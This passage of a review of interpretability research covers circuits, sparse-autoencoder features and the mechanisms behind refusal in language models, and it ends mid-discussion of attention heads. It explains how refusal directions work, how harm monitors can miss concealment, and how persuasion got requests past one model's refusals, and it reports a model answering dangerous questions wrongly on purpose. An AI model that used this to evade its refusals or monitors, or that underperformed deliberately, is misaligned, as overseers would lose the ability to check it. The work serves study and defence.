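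The comparison is also uneven because removing a component circuit takes out far more of the model than removing a neuron circuit. With EAP-IG, a typical component circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains more than 20 of the 26 MLP blocks, and so about four-fifths of all MLP neurons. The average neuron circuit in the same model contains 2,242 neurons, under 1% of the total. It isn't surprising that a model fails at everything without most of its MLP blocks. Circuit size affects the result. When Li and Subramani took the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. When they took only the top 1% of components, the circuit for addition became specific in most models, but from 5% upwards component circuits were mostly unspecific.

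The high necessity of the EAP-IG component circuits should be read with similar caution. The random set was supposed to contain the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, but in the Gemma models too few blocks remain outside the circuit to build one. The neuron figures don't have this problem, and they are about 0.5 under both attribution methods.

### Where the pattern breaks

Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into the components that both tasks use and those that only one uses. For most tasks, the exclusive components mattered to their own task about as much as to the others, or less. Addition was the clearest exception. Ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of its accuracy, but only 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

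The name task is an exception in the other direction, because ablating its neuron circuit left its accuracy unchanged. Ablating the 256 residual-stream features that at least half of the examples shared also left Gemma 2 2B at 100% accuracy. The residual stream includes whatever the attention heads have written, so the absence of heads from a circuit of MLP neurons probably doesn't explain the result. Ablating each example's own top 10% of features reduced the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between examples. However, the second feature ablation removed over a thousand features, so some of the extra damage may come from removing more.

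Logical expressions had low necessity at every level. Some models were barely better than guessing at this task, and ablation can't lower an accuracy that is already near chance.

The two attribution methods also disagree about which units belong in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method altered a component circuit more than changing the task did. Part of the disagreement may arise because RelP treats attention weights as constant, which should make it underrate the heads that steer attention away from John in the name task. A list of components found with one method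 is weak evidence that those particular components make up the mechanism.

### Before or after the output projection

Arora and colleagues' finding that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits depends on where they measured the neurons. Their benchmark tests subject-verb agreement with four sentence templates. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The difference between its scores for the two verbs is m. They chose the highest-scoring units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. To ablate activations, they replaced them with their averages.

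Their tests of a circuit C allow for a preference that remains when every unit is ablated:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(M) is the value for the whole model, m(C) is the value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, m(M without C) is the value when only the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) is the value when everything is ablated. Suppose m(M) is 4, m(∅) is −1, m(C) is 3.5 and m(M without C) is −0.5. Faithfulness is then 4.5/5 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.5/5 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

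Earlier comparisons of neurons with features had used the coordinates of the MLP's output. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden units inside the MLP instead, the circuits became about a hundred times smaller at similar faithfulness. Features still had a small advantage, but it disappeared when the researchers also replaced integrated gradients with RelP. About 200 hidden units then gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness.

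A toy example shows why circuit size depends so much on whether it is measured before or after the projection. Suppose one hidden unit is active only for plural subjects, and its output weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Before the projection, a circuit must include only that unit to capture the signal. Afterward, it must include all four coordinates, because each holds a quarter of the signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the projection can spread one unit's signal over 4,096 coordinates. The circuits grow by less than that, presumably because many hidden units write to the same coordinates and some coordinates matter more than others.

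Rotating the vectors shows why concepts are more likely to line up with hidden units than with output coordinates. Rotating the hidden vector before the nonlinearity would change what the model computes. After the projection, rotating the residual stream would leave the model's behaviour unchanged if every matrix that writes to it or reads from it were adjusted to match, so the architecture favours no particular set of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues hypothesise that this is why their circuits shrank, and their scores are consistent with it. A few hidden units had very high scores, so a circuit built from the highest-scoring units needed few of them. High-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers, while the hidden units were spread over the whole depth of the model.

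Researchers still use the word "neuron" for both the outputs of an MLP block and its hidden units. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that measures MLP neurons at the block's output by default, and at the hidden units only if the user asks for it. The neuron circuit sizes reported in two papers may therefore be counts of different things.

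### Do the results conflict?

Arora and colleagues found that a small set of neurons can control a behaviour, while Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur across examples. Both can be true, because a circuit may be small on every example but consist of different neurons each time.

On agreement, though, the same neurons must recur to some extent, since those chosen on one set of sentences controlled the model's preference on another. The task is unusually uniform because every example depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, whereas two science questions may share little except their format. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) reduced the main agreement pathway in Pythia-1B, a small open model, to 18 neurons and one head. When they replaced these units' activations with those from a sentence whose subject was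 plural instead of singular, or the reverse, the model's preference moved 83% of the way to the other verb. They had found the units with sentences like "The key to the cabinet", but the figure was still 82% on sentences from Wikipedia. The circuit isn't complete, and they picked some of the neurons by hand, but it shows that neurons can recur reliably where a task depends on one simple variable.

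Low reuse also depends on how many neurons one counts. The top 10% in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000 neurons per example, while agreement in the larger Llama 3.1 8B needed about 200. Most of the 24,000 probably have tiny effects, and which ones make the top 10% may vary for unimportant reasons. The few that recur matter a great deal, since ablating them gave the necessity of about 0.5. But neuron reuse stayed far below component reuse at every circuit size Li and Subramani tried, so a stricter cut-off doesn't remove the contrast.

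Neurons can help explain a model's behavior on a single example even without much reuse. Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 with informative descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions.

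### What a dictionary adds

Li and Subramani tested whether learned features combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons, using a public set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, one per layer. Features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Component reuse was above 90% on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons.

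The feature circuits achieved this with about a tenth as many units, 226 on average against 2,242. The selection rule explains at least part of the apparent contradiction with Arora and colleagues. Li and Subramani took 10% of the units that had a score, and only about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example had one, compared with up to 239,616 neurons. They didn't look for the smallest set of neurons that would do the same damage.

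Dictionaries have a clearer advantage for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) studied transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they picked the feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The phrase appeared in the feature's text in 75.6% of cases and in the neuron's text in almost none. A researcher looking for a rare trigger phrase would therefore probably do better with a dictionary than with individual neurons.

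In the later layers, however, many of the features were close copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as a copy if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely match those of a neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations, with the highest share in the largest model.

### What a dictionary distorts

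A dictionary can leave much of the activations unexplained. On Li and Subramani's prompts, the unexplained share of the variance was 6% in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B and 53% in a late one. To keep the model working, the researchers added the missing part back as an error term and held it fixed while they ablated features. Any information about a name in the error term therefore still reaches the later layers when every feature for that name is off. Arora and colleagues instead include the error term in the circuit as a unit, which makes the circuit more faithful but leaves part of it unexplained.

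A more accurate reconstruction can give a worse account of the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear correction for what was missing. This reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct evidently has little effect on the model's predictions.

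Splitting and absorption affect which units a circuit appears to contain. Suppose a Paris feature has absorbed part of a city feature, so the city feature stays off whenever the text mentions Paris. A researcher who ablates the city feature would find that the model still treats Paris as a city, and might wrongly conclude that it does so by a separate mechanism. Larger dictionaries tend to split features more, which could lower reuse. When Li and Subramani tried dictionaries four times as large on three tasks, reuse stayed the same on two and dropped slightly on addition, so splitting is probably not the main reason reuse was low.

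Some dictionaries also introduce sudden changes that don't occur in the model. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k features with the highest scores and sets the others to zero. If k is 2 and the scores are 5, 3.0 and 2.9, an intervention that lowers the second score by 0.2 makes the second feature drop from 3.0 to zero and the third jump from zero to 2.9. Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that switching off one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74 to 89% of cases. The usual circuit-tracing calculation leaves out these swaps. Its median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Recalculating which features are selected cut the error to 0.121, but it made predictions of the model's output worse. When translated back into activations, the swapped features gave a larger change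 than the one that occurred in the model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much a dictionary's features depend on chance in training. In their smallest transcoders, with about 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 had a close match in another run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. In the largest, with a million features, 22,000 had a match, and fewer than half of those were copies. So some features that aren't copies of neurons recur, but they are a small share of the dictionary. If a feature appears in only one run, it is hard to tell whether it reflects the model or the training of the dictionary.

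### Safety claims that rest on one level

Suppose a developer reports finding the circuit that makes a model conceal information, and shows that ablating it stops the concealment. If the circuit consists of heads and MLP blocks, the ablation may have stopped the concealment only by disabling most of the model's abilities. The developer would need to show that other abilities survive, and that ablating circuits for unrelated tasks is less effective at stopping the concealment. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which sent most of its attention to the first token whatever the task. Calling any of these a concealment component would repeat the "Donkey Kong transistor" mistake of naming a general-purpose part after one task that fails without it.

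If the circuit consists of neurons or features, the main risk is that it covers only the examples the developer used. In the name task, for example, the features common to most prompts had no effect on the answer when ablated, and the features that determined the name varied from prompt to prompt. A monitor of the common units could therefore detect the format of the test prompts but miss concealment in a different setting. Testing on prompts with new wording and new content would help rule this out, as Yao and colleagues did with sentences from Wikipedia.

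A circuit can also change during training. In Pythia-1B, agreement was already accurate after 2% of training, when two heads in the last layer carried the information about the subject. By the end of training, a head two layers earlier had become the main route for that information, though accuracy had changed little. Yao and colleagues saw similar shifts in ten training runs of a smaller model. Ordinary behavioural tests would not reveal such a change, so a developer who keeps training a model would have to look for the circuit again.

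All of these experiments used small models, and each of Li and Subramani's tasks has a short, fixed answer. Li and Subramani suggest that larger models may have room for circuits that are both stable across examples and distinct between tasks, but nobody has tested this with their measures. They also note that their results apply less directly to safety methods that change a direction in activation space instead of removing whole components.

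## Refusal: one direction or several mechanisms

Refusal is the best-known safety behaviour that researchers have traced to a direction in activation space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction in the residual stream that distinguishes requests the model refuses from requests it answers. Interventions showed that this direction is a cause of refusal. Later studies with finer access to token positions, features and individual layers found several distinct signals rather than one.

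### A difference of averages

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream x. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (average of x over harmful instructions) − (average of x over harmless instructions).

Subtracting averages removes whatever varies within each set but has the same average in both. If two harmful instructions give (5, 1) and (5, −1), and two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (1, −2), the averages are (5, 0) and (1, 0), and r is (4, 0). The second coordinate, which might track request length, averages out.

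In a chat model's input, a few template tokens after the user's instruction mark where the instruction ends and the reply begins. Arditi and colleagues computed r at each of these tokens in every layer, so a model with five such tokens and 32 layers would have 160 candidates. They chose one by testing how each candidate affected the model's behaviour on 32 more instructions of each type. Once r is scaled to length 1, its dot product with a new activation x measures how strongly x points along the chosen direction.

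A weakness of the method is that the difference in averages includes anything that goes with either harm or refusal, because the model refuses nearly all the harmful instructions and answers nearly all the harmless ones. Suppose one coordinate tracks harm and another tracks refusal, and the averages are (4, 3) for harmful instructions and (0, 0) for harmless ones. Then the difference r is (4, 3), which scales to (0.8, 0.6) at unit length.

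| Request and response | Harm | Refusal | Reading along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 4 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Harmful, answered | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Harmless, refused | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Harmless, answered | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A monitor that predicts refusal whenever the reading is above 2.5 gets the first and last rows right and the middle two wrong. The prompts used to find r come almost entirely from the first and last rows, so testing the monitor on them can't reveal these errors.

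*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined replies in which Qwen3-1.7B declines because it lacks the knowledge, not because the request is dangerous. The raw difference of averages also reflected the topic of the question and how current it was, whereas a trained probe mostly picked out the opening words of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues' direction is less exposed to this problem because they selected it by its effect on behaviour, but all the candidates they chose from could be mixtures.

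### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the two middle rows. They collected harmful requests that versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered, and harmless requests that the models refused. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. At each position, they checked whether the activations for these requests were closer to those for harmful requests that were refused or harmless requests that were answered.

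At the last token of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. A harmful request that the model answered still lay near the other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model refused, so the same request lay near the harmless ones. The team also examined neighbouring tokens and found none where the activations grouped by harm consistently in all three models.

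The last position might also encode harm, and the model might have answered some harmful requests because it had misjudged them by then. To test this, Zhao and colleagues wrote prompts that reverse the usual link between harm and refusal. In an example from their slides, "User wants to make a cake" is followed by a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No". Adding the harm direction to its activations changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

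The cake example alone is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since an intervention that did nothing would also leave the answer at "No". The same question about making a bomb is more informative, because the model normally answers "Certainly" and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". So the direction makes the model produce words of refusal, even when that answer means making a bomb is harmless.

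The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For harm and refusal in Llama 2 it was about 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. That is nearly perpendicular, but still about six times the typical magnitude for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which is about 0.016. The similarity also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions are closely coupled in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and furthest apart in the late ones, and found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher who compared them only in the middle layers might conclude that they were the same.

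Measurements of the harm direction can also be confounded by how an instruction ends. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed the direction at the last token of the instruction in models from 75 training runs. In 71 of them, an instruction's value along this direction depended mostly on what that token was. If harmless requests in a dataset tend to end with a full stop and harmful ones don't, the difference between their average activations will partly reflect the full stop. This could have affected Zhao's grouping test, but it doesn't easily explain the result of the reversed question, because a direction that tracked only punctuation should not change an answer about harm.

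Zhao's team and Arditi's both worked with whole residual-stream vectors. Zhao's team separated the two signals by distinguishing more finely between token positions in the prompt, so it did not need smaller units. Averaging over all the prompt's tokens would have merged the signals again.

### Features for harm and features for refusal

Sparse autoencoders gave a second way to separate harm signals from refusal signals. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. From a dataset with 11 categories of harmful question, they took the seven that the models refused most reliably and found the features with the largest estimated effect on refusal in each. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven categories. They called these refusal features, and those found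 in only some categories harm features.

In a request for a bomb-making tutorial, a harm feature might be active on the word "bomb", while the refusal features are most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt, which fits Zhao's result. To test whether the harm features drive the refusal features, Yeo and colleagues lowered the harm features, and the activity of the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Lowering random feature sets a hundred times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%.

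This is good evidence of a causal chain, but the labels are open to question because they depend on whether a feature recurs across categories, not on what it represents. A feature that represented harm in general would appear in all seven categories and be labelled a refusal feature. Part of the measured effect could then be the effect of specific-harm features on general-harm features. The search also began with features that point in nearly the same direction as Arditi's vector, so it would have missed harm features that don't.

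Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for earlier features that contribute to the refusal direction on individual prompts. Let p be the reading along the refusal direction in layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, and let g be the gradient of p with respect to the activations in layer 5. The score g · d estimates how much p would rise if a feature with direction d were slightly stronger. They scored features on three requests the model normally answers: how to hug someone, how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and how to get a client to pay.

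The highest-scoring features represented sinister readings of each request, including sexual content for the hug, infectious disease for the experiment and scams for the payment. Adding any one of these features made the model refuse for a matching reason. With the disease feature, for example, it warned of a dangerous pathogen. Adding the refusal direction itself to the payment request made the model refuse while also explaining that asking for payment is legitimate. This is roughly what we would expect if the direction produces refusals without a judgement of harm.

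The evidence is limited to three handwritten prompts and one arbitrarily chosen layer. A commenter on the post pointed out that a model may start refusing and only then generate a justification, so the wording of the refusal is weak evidence about its cause. The features' effect on p doesn't depend on that wording.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline for reasons that have little to do with harm, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something the model can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used four datasets to build 11 categories in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, requests that treat the model as a person, incomplete questions, and harmless requests that sound harmful. They computed one direction per category from 32 prompts of each class,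 in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an early 7B Qwen model.

In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

The team then added each direction while the model answered 200 prompts, 100 that it should refuse and 100 harmless ones. They had chosen the prompts so that the model refused exactly half of each type without intervention. With almost any of the directions added, it refused nearly everything. In Gemma, the refusal rate rose to 92–100% on the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% on the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One made the model stress that it isn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others led to moral objections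 or legal disclaimers.

A simple decomposition shows how directions can differ so much and still do the same job. Let each be the sum of a shared part c and a part of its own, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. If the own parts have the same length t, the cosine between any two directions is

cosine = |c|² / (|c|² + t²).

When the shared part c and each direction's own part are equally long, the cosine is 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. Adding either direction adds c, which would account for the refusal, while the direction's own part would account for the style. Joad and colleagues found support for this explanation with sparse autoencoders. A small core of features recurred across the categories, and a long tail of features appeared in only one or a few. But the sum above can't explain the nearly perpendicular pairs, because c would have to be almost zero for them.

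The directions also seem equivalent partly because of a ceiling effect, since refusal rates can't differ once a model refuses everything. The team reports the same trade-off at lower strengths, though some directions took effect more gradually. The one clear exception in the main results was in Qwen, where adding the direction for incomplete questions left refusals almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%. Other tests indicated that refusals of incomplete or impossible requests depend partly on components that the safety direction doesn't capture.

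### A refusal assembled during the reply

Most of these results concern the model's state before it produces its first word. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, also tracked that state during the reply. They mainly studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer after the first contains 128 feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through six of them. They used 100 pairs of requests, each with a malicious request and a matching harmless one, in English and five Indian languages.

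They built two directions independently of each other. The harm direction is the difference between malicious and harmless prompts, measured at the input. The refusal direction is the difference between refusals and compliant replies, measured where the model gives its verdict. The cosine between them was at most 0.10 in every layer. The harm signal was weak and clearest around layer 9 of 19, while the change that accompanied refusal grew from a length of 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in the last layer. (Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth, which probably explains some of that growth.)

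When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm signal in layer 10, a refusal became less likely at the output, although it should have become more likely if refusal were a direct read-out of that signal. They tracked the effect by converting each layer's vector into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. Compared with no intervention, the log-probability of a refusal word was 1.70 higher in layer 10, 0.62 higher in layer 14 and 1.31 lower at the output. However, when they repeated the push at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the malicious requests it had previously answered and 4% of harmless ones. A push of the same size in a random direction made it refuse about 13% of the malicious requests.

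The refusal direction, by contrast, distinguished refusals from other replies well but produced a refusal in at most one of five trials. This is consistent with Arditi's result, because Arditi's team also compared harmful with harmless prompts. The closest counterpart to its direction in Sarvam is therefore the harm direction, which did cause refusals.

Kompella and Mahajan found opposing effects within the last layer when they examined its components separately. By a gradient-based estimate, the feed-forward experts contributed +9.5 towards a refusal word and the attention block contributed −8.9. A researcher who saw only the combined effect of 0.6 might conclude that the layer does little. When Kompella and Mahajan halved the attention block's output, the model refused 54% of the malicious requests that it had been answering. They found a similar opposition between two late layers of a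 second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which contributed +10.2 and −10.2.

That second model doesn't reason before it answers, so the finding that refusal builds up over the reply comes from Sarvam alone. The paper concludes that Sarvam's weaker refusals in Indian languages are not caused by a failure to detect harm, because the harm direction is nearly the same in all six languages, with a cosine of about 0.9 between English and the others. But the harm signal was considerably stronger in English, with a length of 37 compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages, so weaker detection may be part of the problem.

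### Self-repair and redundancy

Ablating units one at a time to find which of them produce a refusal runs into self-repair, the tendency of later units to make up for part of the loss. *Interpretability in the Wild* had noticed such backup heads in the name task, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described whole attention layers that compensate for one another. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text with

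self-repair = (change in the score of the correct word) − (change in the head's direct contribution).

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. If ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the drop is less than half of the head's direct contribution.

In Pythia-1B, many heads showed partial self-repair across a million tokens. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the compensation happens without any other unit responding. A transformer divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's length before computing word scores. Removing one contribution usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. If they grow by 2% and the word's score was 15, the score rises by 0.3, enough to account for the whole repair in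 the example.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of what looks like repair is not a response to damage. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and varied the signal in the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. A later unit's contribution to the verdict followed a straight line,

E = a + γλ,

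where λ is 1 in normal use, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Take a unit with a = 0.5 and γ = −2. It normally contributes −1.5, so it works against the verdict. When the signal disappears it contributes 0.5, and an experimenter sees a helpful gain of 2, although the unit is following the same rule as before. A true backup would stay at its usual level and switch on only after enough of the signal had gone. The two accounts differ at intermediate values, and there the line held well. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights with a negative γ.

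*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found redundant refusal features that stay inactive unless earlier ones are suppressed. A true backup would behave this way, but so could a steady linear change in a feature's input, because a dictionary feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. Nobody has yet run the test with intermediate values on refusal.

Redundancy can mislead even without any compensation. If five features each add 2 to the reading along the refusal direction, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 6, removing any one feature leaves a total of 8 and the model still refuses. Testing the features one at a time would therefore make all five look dispensable. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports something similar for neurons in four models. Two methods of choosing the most important 1% of neurons produced sets with a Jaccard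 overlap of only 3 to 6%, compared with 0.5% for random sets, yet either set was enough to make a model refuse.

The coarse level has an advantage here because the direction captures the total of 10, regardless of which features contributed to it. This may explain why Arditi and colleagues found a clear cause, while a search through single units finds many weak ones.

### A bottleneck or an average?

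The single direction could be a bottleneck, where many different concerns raise the same signal and later layers use only that signal. It could also be an average over separate mechanisms, which looks like one mechanism because researchers pooled their prompts.

Lee, Breck and Arditi's results favour a bottleneck, in which many inputs feed one output. Features for sex, disease and fraud all increased activation along one direction, and the model refused. The shared core in Joad's study and the drop in Yeo's refusal features when harm features weaken also support a bottleneck. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harm directions vary between types of risk while refusal directions are more alike, as we would expect from a bottleneck.

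Other findings don't fit a strict bottleneck. According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that several independent directions can each mediate refusal. Their test for independence required more than perpendicularity, because directions that are perpendicular in one layer can still influence each other through the next. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the general refusal direction only partly overlaps the direction for mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Its probes distinguished these mistaken refusals from refusals of harmful requests perfectly from the early layers on. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompts also differ, and a probe can detect that difference before the model has settled on a response.

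The direction seems to be a partial bottleneck for whether a model refuses harmful requests, at least in the conventional chat models of up to 72 billion parameters that Arditi's team studied. It averages over different reasons for refusing and different styles of refusal. Refusals of incomplete or impossible requests partly bypass it, and in Sarvam the harm direction, which can cause refusals, is nearly perpendicular to the change that produces them. None of the finer studies covers a model as large as Arditi's largest, so bigger models may separate the mechanisms either more or less than the models in those studies.

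### Is the model about to refuse, and did it recognise the harm?

Projecting a chat model's activation onto the refusal direction is probably enough to predict whether the model is about to refuse. This takes little compute, needs only one vector per prompt, and doesn't require knowing which features or neurons produced the signal. If the model reasons before replying, a measurement taken before the reasoning may be too early to predict refusal.

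The same reading can't establish whether the model recognised a request as harmful, because the refusal signal is low whenever the model answers a dangerous question. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the remedy depends on whether the model recognised the harm. A model that didn't needs more or better safety training data, whereas one that did and answered anyway needs a repair to the link between recognition and refusal. Refusal rates don't distinguish these cases. The researchers tried to separate them with a probe but withdrew the attempt because the probe didn't carry over reliably to the kinds of prompt they were studying.

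Zhao and colleagues had more success with a detector based on the harm signal at the last token of the instruction. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The harm signal also stayed largely intact in models retrained to accept harmful instructions. These results suggest that models often represent a request as harmful even when they answer it.

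Yeo and colleagues' comparison of two probes shows how easily the two questions get confused. They trained both probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, one using the full residual stream and the other only the refusal features. The test included harmful requests in disguised wording that the model had answered, and they counted a probe as right if it classed these as harmless, as the model's behaviour implied. The refusal-feature probe scored 85% in Gemma and 66% in Llama, while the full-stream probe scored 52% and 3%. But a safety team would want a harm detector to flag those requests, so the full-stream probe's low scores could mean that it detected harm correctly. The test can't show whether it did, because it contained no harmless requests, and a probe that called everything harmful would have scored about the same as the full-stream probe in Llama.

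A developer who wants to know whether a model recognised harm therefore has to validate a harm detector separately. The test has to include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, and wording and punctuation must not reveal which are harmful. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of the open OLMo models, warns that a direction can score well on familiar prompts by relying on superficial wording. It also found that subcategories of harm do not share a single direction, so a detector built from one type of danger may miss another. A separate detector is most needed when a model recognises the danger but gives a wrong answer instead of refusing, since neither the refusal direction nor a count of refusals would reveal this.

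## Wrong answers to dangerous questions: what an attention head is doing

A model can respond to a dangerous request with a wrong answer instead of a refusal. Purvi Goel and colleagues describe a case in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fairly small Anthropic model, correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, which had two options each. When each question came with a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The team traced the errors to attention heads that normally pick out the right option, and had to examine both heads and features to explain the errors.

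### How a head works

An attention head reads the residual-stream vector x of the current token and the vector xᵢ of each token i up to and including that one. It multiplies them by three learned matrices, Q, K and V, to get a query, keys and values:

q = Qx, kᵢ = Kxᵢ, vᵢ = Vxᵢ.

The attention score of token i is the dot product of the query with that token's key, sᵢ = q · kᵢ. (Most models also divide it by a constant.) A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

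aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over all tokens j up to the current one).

The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, and another matrix converts the sum to the size of the residual stream. Suppose the query is (2, 1) and the two tokens to read from have keys (1, 2) and (1, −1). Their scores are 4 and 1, so their weights are about 95% and 5%, and the output consists almost entirely of the first token's value.

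*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats these steps as two separate circuits. The query-key circuit determines where the head attends, and the output-value circuit determines what it moves from there.

The weights make up the head's attention pattern, which shows where the head attends but not why, because different contributions can add up to the same score. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, when studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. They found 32 heads and 13 MLPs that together accounted for 80% of the direct push towards the right letter. Some of these heads attended from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copied it to the output.

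These "correct letter" heads were easy to recognise from their attention patterns. To find out what the heads select for, Lieberum and colleagues compressed their queries and keys to three dimensions. These dimensions seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "second item". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explained only part of the heads' behaviour.

### One head with several jobs, one job across several heads

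A head's role on one kind of prompt may not be its only role. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimate that at least 90% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. They joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer end to end and trained sparse autoencoders on the result, so that one feature could draw on several heads. To measure a head's share of a feature, they divided the length of that head's part of the feature's direction by the sum of the lengths of all the parts. If the parts have lengths 3, 1 and 0, the heads' shares are 75%, 25% and 0%. For each head, they then inspected the ten features in which it had its largest shares.

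Conversely, several heads sometimes perform a function together that no single head performs alone. In attention superposition, a model fits more attention-related features than it has heads by spreading each feature over several of them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model that learned to represent five such features with two heads.

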